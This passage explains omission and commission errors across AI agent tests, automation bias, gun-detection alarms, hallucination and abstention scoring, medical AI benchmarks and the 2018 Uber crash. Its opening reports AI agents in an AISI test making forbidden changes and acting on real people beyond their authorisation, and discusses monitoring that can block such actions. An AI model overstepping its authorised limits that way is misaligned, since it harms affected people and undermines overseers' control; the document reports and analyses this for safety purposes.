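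Somebody still has to define the limits. Lemkin had given instructions forbidding changes, but no mechanism enforced them. AISI had allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that instruction had not seemed necessary before. A program that checked actions only against AISI's written rules would probably have let them through. AISI now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

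Pan and colleagues put these failures in a separate category, agentic conduct, which covers violations of authorisation, honesty, privacy and oversight, even when the agent's technical components work. They place recent security tests, including AISI's, at all four levels of their classification, from a technical fault that opens a route out of the test environment to weak supervision. The technical fault does not apply to AISI's case, since the internet access was intentional and no agent broke out.

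With the 28-cause table, the best solution is probably to record OO4 for the missing check and note the unauthorised action separately as a commission error without a code. In some runs the order rule prevents this, because an analyst would stop at the input stage for agents with incorrect instructions but continue to later stages for the others. The same behaviour would then receive different codes.

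### People who rely on automation

Human approval is a remedy only if the person checks properly. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) applied the terms omission and commission to people who use an automated aid. A user makes an omission error by missing an event that the aid did not flag, and a commission error by following a wrong recommendation even though other valid evidence contradicts it.

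Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives details of what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons at certain points on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong recommendation on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

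| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed (6 events) | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of the whole experiment. Participants with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12, for a net gain of five. If participants had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the gain would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. This calculation treats all events as equally important, although a missed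 engine fire matters more than a late button press.

The students made errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports a similar result for professional pilots in a simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

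Skitka's next experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no measurable difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" next to every recommendation. Students who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other students. Unlike a recommendation, a missing announcement gives the user no sign that there is something to check.

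Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling such errors "over-reliance", because the word suggests that users are merely too trusting. People make omission errors with alerting systems for several reasons, and better training addresses only some of them. Skitka's results are consistent with this, at least for students who had little experience with the task.

### Silence as reassurance

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose that clinicians read an AI system's silence as a sign that the patient is well. They call this AI Omission Trust. They support the hypothesis with existing theory and a thought experiment but have not tested it.

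In the thought experiment, an AI system examines chest X-rays and finds 95% of lung nodules. Whenever it flags one, the hospital requires the radiologist to record an independent opinion before seeing the AI's finding, which protects against false alarms. If the system reports no findings, the hospital doesn't require this step, and the radiologist may look less carefully at scans where the system has missed a nodule. The hospital would record the missed nodule as the radiologist's oversight, without mentioning the AI system. Ackoff noticed a similar gap in company accounts.

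A radiologist can reasonably be somewhat reassured when the system reports no findings. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a nodule, and the system misses 10 of them and correctly clears 90% of the healthy patients. It then reports no findings for 8,830 patients, whose probability of having a nodule is about 0.1%, compared with 2% before the scan was analyzed. A radiologist who normally finds 80% of nodules would find eight of the 10 the system missed. If the system's report made the radiologist half as likely to find them, the radiologist would miss six instead of two.

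Six missed nodules is still fewer than the 40 that the radiologist would miss without the system, provided that the radiologist confirms every nodule the system flags. The advantage would be smaller if both tend to miss the same faint nodules. The comparison also hides that some patients whose nodules go unnoticed are worse off with the system, because an attentive radiologist would have diagnosed them correctly.

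Karraz and Shahin distinguish their idea from automation bias, which they restrict to recommendations that a system actually makes. Skitka and her colleagues defined automation bias more broadly and had already measured what happens when an aid is silent. Their students missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce, and training did not reduce that kind of error. Both findings are indirect evidence for Karraz and Shahin's hypothesis. But the students were also busy with a joystick, and they may have stopped watching the gauges without drawing any conclusion from the silence. A direct test would compare how thoroughly radiologists search the same scans when the system is switched off and when it reports no findings.

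## Counting missed and false results in image recognition and language models

A cause code helps explain a single failure. To measure how often a system fails, testers count its wrong results. In satellite mapping and medicine, they call a missed item (a false negative) an omission and a wrongly reported item (a false positive) a commission, whatever the cause. The two counts produce different rates, and one can look good while the other is very bad.

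### Two rates with different denominators

The omission rate is the share of real items that the system missed. The commission rate is the share of reported items that were wrong.

omission rate = missed items / items that should be there = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

commission rate = wrong items / items reported = FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision

TP is the number of correct reports, as in the F1 score. Recall is the share of real items that the system found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct.

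Suppose 200 people step onto the track at the level crossing in a month. The alarm rings for 180 of them and also rings 60 times when no one is on the track. The omission rate is 20 missed people out of 200, or 10%, and the commission rate is 60 false alarms out of 240 alarms, or 25%.

The commission rate is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which divides the number of false alarms by the number of occasions when there should have been no alarm. At one picture a second, the camera takes about 2.6 million pictures of an empty track in a month, so the false-alarm rate is only 0.002%. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise that figure even though the signaller finds nobody on the track after one alarm in four.

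### One mislabelled item, two errors

Mapmakers who classify land from satellite images check their work with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the map's labels with what is on the ground. In this invented example, surveyors have visited 300 points.

| | Really forest | Really crops | Really wetland | Total on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as forest | 90 | 12 | 18 | 120 |
| Mapped as crops | 8 | 135 | 7 | 150 |
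| Mapped as wetland | 2 | 3 | 25 | 30 |
| Total on the ground | 100 | 150 | 50 | 300 |

The map labels 18 wetland points as forest. Each is an omission for wetland, because the map leaves out wetland that exists, and a commission for forest, because the map adds forest that does not. The columns give omission rates of 10% for forest, 10% for crops and 50% for wetland. The rows give commission rates of 25%, 10% and 17%, in the same order. The map is right at 250 of the 300 points, or 83%, although it misses half of the wetland.

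When every item has one correct label and receives exactly one label, each mislabelled item is both an omission from the correct class and a commission in the wrong one, so 50 mislabelled items produce 50 of each. Similarly, when an alarm system misses a person at a level crossing, it also falsely reports that the track is clear. People call this an omission because they care about detecting the person, not the empty track. In free text, the two counts can differ because a summary can leave out a fact without putting anything in its place.

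### When to raise an alarm

Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces omissions and increases commissions. The best setting depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Ringing the alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × cost of a miss. The alarm should ring when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

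p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If failing to warn about a person on the track is 999 times as bad as stopping a train for nothing, the alarm threshold is 1/1,000. The man at dusk, with a score of 0.2, would then have set off the alarm, even though that score indicated that the track was probably clear.

The formula works only if the scores are real probabilities, so that about 20% of the pictures with a score of 0.2 show a person. Many models' scores are not. The formula also treats each alarm separately. At a threshold of 1/1,000, nearly all alarms could be false, and a signaller who has checked an empty track 500 times may stop checking. Each false alarm then does more harm than delaying one train, because it also makes a later miss more likely.

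### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose a camera system looks for guns, one frame in a million shows a gun, and the software detects 99% of guns and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of the other frames. A million frames produce 0.99 correct alarms on average and about 100 false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is:

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.98%

The detector misses 1% of guns (its omission rate), and about 99% of its alarms are false (its commission rate). Finding every gun would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, because correct alarms would rise only from 0.99 to 1 per million frames. To make half of the alarms real, the developers would need to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in a million frames.

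Checking each alarm a second time can help more than using a better camera. If 100 of 10,000 alarms are real, and reviewers judge 95% of both real and false alarms correctly, they confirm 95 real alarms and 495 false ones. A confirmed alarm therefore has a 16% chance of being real. The reviewers cancel the other 9,410 alarms, five of which are real, so a cancelled alarm has about a one in 1,900 chance of being real.

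These probabilities justify different actions. Suppose looking at a picture counts as a loss of 1, sending armed police to a school as a loss of 50,000 and missing a gun as a loss of one million. Looking is then justified when the probability of a gun is above one in a million, but sending the police is justified only when it is above 4.8%. In the example, the probability is above 4.8% for a confirmed alarm, below it for an unreviewed alarm and far below it for a cancelled one.

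### The gun that Omnilert missed in Nashville

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches images from schools' existing security cameras for guns. The company claims that more than 600 schools have used it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville. Omnilert's gun-detection software raised no alarm before the shooting. Musa reported for CNN that the school district had spent about $1 million on the software. District officials said the gunman had been too far from the cameras, and Omnilert's chief executive said the gun had not been visible.

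Omnilert later gave more detail in a statement to WPLN News (*He survived the Antioch High shooting*). It said the district had connected the software to about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria, but it pointed at a different part of the room from where the gunman was. The same camera later raised alarms when police officers arrived with drawn guns. Omnilert concluded that its system "did not malfunction in any way". The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, and a student who survived a gunshot wound has sued it.

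Both explanations may be partly true, and the disagreement affects the omission rate. Omnilert in effect counts guns visible to a connected camera, while parents presumably care about guns in the school. Suppose the software detects 99% of visible guns, and a gun is equally likely to appear in front of any camera. If the software runs on a quarter of the cameras, it finds about 25% of the guns the school's cameras could have shown. Its omission rate is 1% by the company's count and about 75% by the parents', before counting guns hidden in bags.

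If the company is right, the failure would fall under code OI3 in the table, a missing channel of information, and the repair would be to connect or turn more cameras. The district has since added Omnilert to more cameras and installed another company's detectors in its middle and high schools.

### The crisp packet near Baltimore

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a packet of Doritos. Omnilert's software raised an alarm, and police officers later arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and found no weapon.

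School staff had already cancelled the alert by then. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. |
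| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The review therefore led to the alert being cancelled within two minutes, but the principal did not know about it. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, described the findings of an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message and paused the video to enlarge the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message about the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after trying to contact the safety staff and speaking to the police.

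The district sends alerts to principals for information only, while its safety staff decide whether to call the police. But a principal who receives a picture of a possible gun has a strong reason to act on it. Sending the message after the review would have prevented this, but would delay the alert by a minute or two whenever a gun is real. A fix without this delay would be to require recipients to acknowledge every cancellation, as in certified messaging, so that the safety staff could phone anyone who had not responded. The missed cancellation resembles OO3, a message that does not reach the right recipient in time, although here the message arrived and the recipient overlooked it.

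People disagree about what the software reacted to. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other image problems, while the inspector general pointed to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand. Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. Their complaint, which no court has tested, alleges that the software identified the packet as a gun with 90% confidence and that Omnilert's own reviewers forwarded the alert, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

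If the 90% figure is correct, it was probably not the kind of probability that the threshold formula requires. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the software had sent since 2023 required a call to the police. Unless the other alerts had far lower scores, the chance of a real threat at a score of 90% is much smaller than 90%.

The figure of less than 1% matches the worked example by coincidence, and it is not an exact measure of the commission rate. An alert about an armed police officer on school grounds, for example, would be correct but would not require a call. Omnilert's false-alarm rate per frame must also be far lower than the example's 0.01%. If the software examined one frame a second from each of the district's more than 7,000 cameras, it would process about 605 million frames a day, and a rate of 0.01% would produce about 60,000 false alerts.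 Even at the lower rate, very few alerts led to a justified call because guns are so rare.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, noting that the software considers moving objects, not race or gender. This reasoning is weak because a system can make more mistakes about one group without using group membership as an input, as Amazon's hiring tool did. A proper test would compare false alerts per hour of footage for different groups of students under similar lighting. The investigators' other findings still stand, including a warning reported in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that the district loses control over the alerts once the police are involved, which can create danger even after the district has cancelled an alert.

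The *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, also treats the handling of the cancellation as central to the case. The students want a court to bar the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. These measures would reduce the harm from each false alarm without changing the software's error rates.

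### Invented and omitted content

When a language model invents something, people call it a hallucination, which is an error of commission. Leaving out something important has no equally popular name. Omissions are also harder to count, because the tester first needs a complete list of what the text should contain. AbsenceBench solved this by deleting lines from known documents. For real tasks, experts usually have to write the list.

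AI tools that help scientists survey published research can omit many relevant studies. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* (Cox, Osorio Mosquera and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of such tools by Clark and colleagues. Tools that searched for relevant studies missed between 68% and 96% of them. When AI tools decided which studies to keep, the median rate of wrong exclusions was 28%, compared with 10% for wrong inclusions. A scientist can spot an irrelevant study by reading it, but can't tell from the finished survey that a study is missing. Cox and colleagues therefore left the search to a human researcher and used AI only for later steps.

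AI scribes show how much the balance between omissions and commissions depends on the input. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that records which medicines a patient takes. Ten pharmacists acted out 110 interviews with patients while wearing smart glasses that filmed the medicine packets. The researchers used ten recordings to refine their instructions to the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested it on the other 100. The scribe had to fill in 2,160 fields, such as the patient's date of birth or the strength of a tablet, and pharmacists checked the entries against records made by people. The researchers then repeated the test using only the sound.

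| | Video and sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fields | 2,114 (98%) | 1,750 (81%) |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Commissions | 36 | 52 |
| Omissions as a share of all fields | 0.5% | 16.6% |
| Commissions as a share of the fields filled in | 1.7% | 2.9% |

The scribe made more than three times as many commissions as omissions with video, but almost seven omissions for every commission without it. Most of the difference came from the strength and form of the medicines, which the scribe recorded correctly in 97% of cases with video and 28% without, presumably because the speakers seldom read the label aloud. This is a clear example of OI3, because the model was the same in both tests and adding the video channel removed nearly all of the omissions. Commissions fell much less, from 52 to 36, and that drop could be due to chance.

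The two counts also depend on whether a wrong entry counts as one error or two. If the scribe writes down the wrong date of birth, it has added a false date and left out the true one. A mapmaker would count both errors, but Menz and colleagues count only the commission. By the mapmaker's convention, the scribe with video made 46 omissions and 36 commissions, so omissions would again outnumber commissions. In one case, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. The researchers classified this as a commission because the field contained a wrong entry, but a doctor who prescribed from the record would not know about the allergy.

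The omissions in this study were also unusually easy to notice because the scribe marked each field it could not fill. A pharmacist could look at the packet and complete the entry. An ordinary clinical note is free text, so nothing marks an omission. Menz and colleagues cite a study of 14 such notes from an audio-only scribe. The notes averaged 400 words and contained more than 20 errors each, over 80% of them omissions.

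The test conditions favoured video because every simulated patient had all the packets at hand, the labels were new and the lighting was good. The researchers had also refined the scribe's instructions using video recordings. They accept that it might have done better with sound alone if they had adapted the instructions to it, though the audio would still have lacked any tablet strength that nobody mentioned.

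### Errors in medical advice

Medical advice is harder to score than a form because several plans can be acceptable. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They altered the details to protect patients and chose ten cases from each of ten specialties. They also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, making 1,100 cases in total.

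For the 100 original cases, the team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as a commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 indicated potential for severe harm, and the team counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed. A language model then compared each answer with the list. Its assessments matched those of physicians about as closely as the physicians' assessments matched one another.

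One study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The systems' advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's advice.

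Someone who does nothing can only make omissions, so the 37% figure for doing nothing is the share of cases with at least one action whose absence could cause severe harm. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, and each occurred in a different case, that system left out a critical action in about 20% of all cases, which is more than half of the cases that required one.

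An 80% share of errors does not prove that omissions are more frequent relative to the opportunities for them. A list with many necessary actions and few dangerous ones would produce mostly omissions even if a model answered at random. Comparing recall with precision is fairer because each has its own denominator. Recall was lower than precision for nearly all the systems. Wu and colleagues weight both measures by severity, counting a moderate error as eight mild ones and a severe error as 24. Suppose a case calls for one critical action, two moderately important ones and four minor ones. A model that gives all but the critical action covers six of seven actions, or 86%, but its weighted recall is only 20/44, or 45%.

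Some omissions may be due to short answers rather than missing knowledge. Asking for complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. The grading was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned advice to the patient and follow-up appointments, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the results as potential harm if a doctor treated the advice as complete, not as a rate of injuries.

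In a randomised study of whether doctors would fill gaps in the models' answers, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of leading models working alone. The physicians made omission errors, often leaving out appropriate actions that the model had suggested, whereas Skitka's students had followed wrong recommendations too readily. If the physicians had adopted all of the model's suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than either their own answers or the model's.

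### When a model should say "I don't know"

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess and risk a commission error, or leave the question unanswered. Models often guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace language models' false answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge collection of text. It cannot work out a person's birthday from other facts, because birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. In the second stage, further training could teach the model to abstain, but most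 tests award points only for correct answers, which rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers this way.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

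This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model gains by answering only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The result is equivalent to the alarm formula, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and the point lost by abstaining as the loss from a miss. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would be worthwhile from 67% confidence upwards.

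Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answers to 60 questions and 20% sure of its answers to another 40, and both estimates are accurate. The last row uses the penalty for a 75% threshold.

| | Answers everything | Abstains on the 40 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65 | 57 |
| Wrong answers | 35 | 3 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 40 |
| Score without a penalty | 65 | 57 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −40 | 48 |

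Abstaining cuts a model's commission rate from 35% to 5% of the answers given, but raises the share of questions without a correct answer from 35% to 43%. Ordinary grading by accuracy therefore favours the model that answers every question, even though it makes almost 12 times as many mistakes. A single accuracy figure combines wrong answers and abstentions, so a useful report gives them separately.

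The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not that it will do so. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined this with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. Without a stated threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. That would be the right policy if wrong answers were penalised by about 0.63 points, a mild penalty for a model that people consult about medicines.

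The researchers then gave the model explicit thresholds. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. Each extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold, so when the threshold rose by 20 points, the model needed about 30 more points of confidence to be equally willing to answer. It had been willing to guess without a stated threshold, but was somewhat too cautious when given one. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking how a model responds to thresholds by comparing its accuracy and errors at several of them, which seems necessary if a stated threshold changes behaviour only approximately as intended.

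### The cost of not answering

Kalai and colleagues give an abstention zero points, which suits a quiz. In medicine, silence can be harmful, as the 37% for doing nothing in Wu and colleagues' study shows. If an abstention costs a points and a wrong answer costs c, answering is better when p − (1 − p) × c is greater than −a. This gives a new threshold:

p > (c − a) / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. If abstaining loses 4 points, the threshold falls to 50%. A model that keeps the higher threshold would then withhold many answers that are worth giving. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user. They add that a model can hedge, leave out an uncertain detail or ask a question,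 so it seldom has to choose between guessing and abstaining completely.

*IatroBench* (2026) scored six models' medical answers separately for omission harm, caused by what they left out, and commission harm, caused by what they wrongly included. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 for Claude Opus to 2.28 for Llama 4 Maverick. Average commission harm was below 0.5 for four of the models and about 0.6 for the other two. Opus also graded the answers, so its own good result deserves some caution.

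The weight given to each kind of harm can change which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for commission harm and 1.13 for omission harm, while Opus scored 0.16 and 0.79. A hospital that considered only commission harm would choose GPT-5.2. If it weighted both kinds equally, it would choose Opus, with a total of 0.95 against 1.22.

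## Two self-driving car crashes classified step by step

Error rates measure how often a system fails but don't explain individual failures. A serious crash usually involves several errors within a few seconds, so a single cause code seldom explains it. An analyst can instead classify each error separately and then ask which of them mattered. Two crashes have public records detailed enough for this. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

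### The procedure

The analysis has five steps:

1. Write a timeline of what the system detected, concluded and did, from recorded data where they exist.
2. State what should have happened at each point, and by what standard.
3. Mark each departure from that standard as an omission or a commission.
4. Assign the departure to the input, processing or output stage, with a cause code if one fits.
5. Ask whether correcting this departure alone would have prevented the harm.

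Hindsight can distort the second step, because anyone who knows that a car hit somebody can say it should have braked. The standard should therefore be something that existed before the crash, such as traffic law, the developer's own rules or the performance of equipment already on sale. The fourth step applies the table's order rule only within each departure, whereas the rule in the table would end the whole search at the earliest stage with an error.

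The fifth step may produce several answers, since different changes can each be sufficient. It may also produce none. For example, if the camera at the level crossing does not work in the dark and the alarm message would have got stuck in the network anyway, repairing only one of these faults would not save anyone.

### The Uber crash second by second

The data on the Tempe crash come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, from the central reservation towards the right-hand kerb. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distances with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's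 seat to take over in an emergency.

Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on this label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software then used the goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software disregarded its earlier positions and treated it as new.

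| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
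| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do this, and it detected an emergency. A feature called action suppression then delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. At 0.2 seconds the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually.

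The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### Classifying the departures in Tempe

| Departure | Standard | Kind of error | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. | Factory equipment | Commission by Uber, which left the car without a backup | OO4 for the missing backup |
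| The software had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk. | Uber's operator training | Omission | OI1 or OP1 |
| It disregarded earlier positions when a label changed. | Data already collected | Omission | OP1 |
| It expected a bicycle moving sideways to follow the lane. | Data already collected | Commission | CP2 |
| It delayed braking and then planned only a gradual slowdown. | The car's braking capacity | Commission in the logic, omission in the action | CP2 |
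| The operator watched her phone. | Uber's phone ban | Omission | None |
| Uber seldom checked what its operators were doing. | Uber's own monitoring cameras | Omission | None |

Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included moving dummies that simulated pedestrians. The evidence supports classifying the failure to provide for such pedestrians as OP1. The sensors had detected Herzberg for more than five seconds, and Uber's repair was to let the software predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, which changed the logic and not the data. Chanda and Banerjee's reasoning about the Las Vegas shuttle would instead make the failure OI1, a situation left out.

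Disregarding the earlier positions was a serious loss, because the software needs at least two positions to calculate an object's direction and speed. If a person is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and half a second later is 5.3 metres from it, they are approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in less than four seconds. The second reading alone would show only that something is 5.3 metres from the path.

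This does not fully explain the wrong predictions. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle", so the software could use a full second of positions. At 1.4 metres per second, Herzberg would have moved 1.4 metres sideways in that time, yet the software predicted she would continue along the neighbouring lane. The goal it had assigned to bicycles presumably outweighed her movement, although the NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on more factors than its timeline lists. If so, keeping the old positions would not have been enough without also changing how the software used goals.

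Adding a goal for jaywalkers might not have been enough either, because the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB is somewhat ambiguous about why. In one passage, it says the label was missing because she was not at a crosswalk. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not give them the goal of jaywalking, which suggests that the wrong label was a separate error.

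The braking delay shows why an analyst has to specify whether "omission" describes the car's behavior or the fault that caused it. The car failed to brake, which is an omission, but the cause was a rule Uber had written to delay braking. Uber fixed the fault by removing the rule, so the repair test classifies it as a commission error at the processing stage.

Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking for technical reasons. The radars in Uber's system and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber had in effect avoided a bad interaction between technologies (CO3) by removing one of them. After the crash, it changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on priority rules so that both systems could run together.

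### Which correction would have prevented the collision?

An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The Volvo's own braking system would probably have saved her too. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

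Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British research organisation Thatcham Research obtained a similar result on a closed course, using the same car model and speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

Removing the one-second delay would have achieved much less. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and, based on the recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by no more than 5 m/s² per second, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time left.

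While the braking builds up at this rate, the speed lost after t seconds is:

speed lost = ½ × 5 × t²

After 1.2 seconds, the car would have slowed by 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph, and would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. This assumes that the software would have braked as hard as it could, but Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would prevent a collision, and otherwise to slow down gradually. If Uber had removed only the delay, the car would have begun slowing gradually one second earlier.

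| Change | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Remove the delay only | Little difference |
| Also allow braking to reduce the severity of a crash | Impact at about 35 mph |
| Also let braking build up four times as fast, as Uber did later | Impact at about 23 mph |
| Use the car's full braking capacity immediately | The car stops after about 21 metres, just short of Herzberg |

These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes. They also ignore Herzberg's movement while the car slowed down, which could have taken her out of its path. In the simulations where Volvo's system avoided her, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its way.

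The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But Uber relied on her because its software was experimental. The company also had evidence that operators sometimes ignored the phone ban. It had identified 18 violators between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it rarely reviewed the videos from its in-car cameras. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

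The fifth step therefore identifies more than one cause. Either an attentive operator or the Volvo's own braking would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, even with Uber's software unchanged.

### Why OP4 is a poor description

Chanda and Banerjee give the crash one code, OP4, for insufficient or slow processing. In their account, which relies on press reports, the software failed to predict the collision at least 1.2 seconds before impact, as it needed to do to activate emergency braking. The NTSB's data show that the software did recognise the emergency at 1.2 seconds, but it was programmed to hold back the braking. The NTSB had published these findings almost three years before Chanda and Banerjee's paper appeared.

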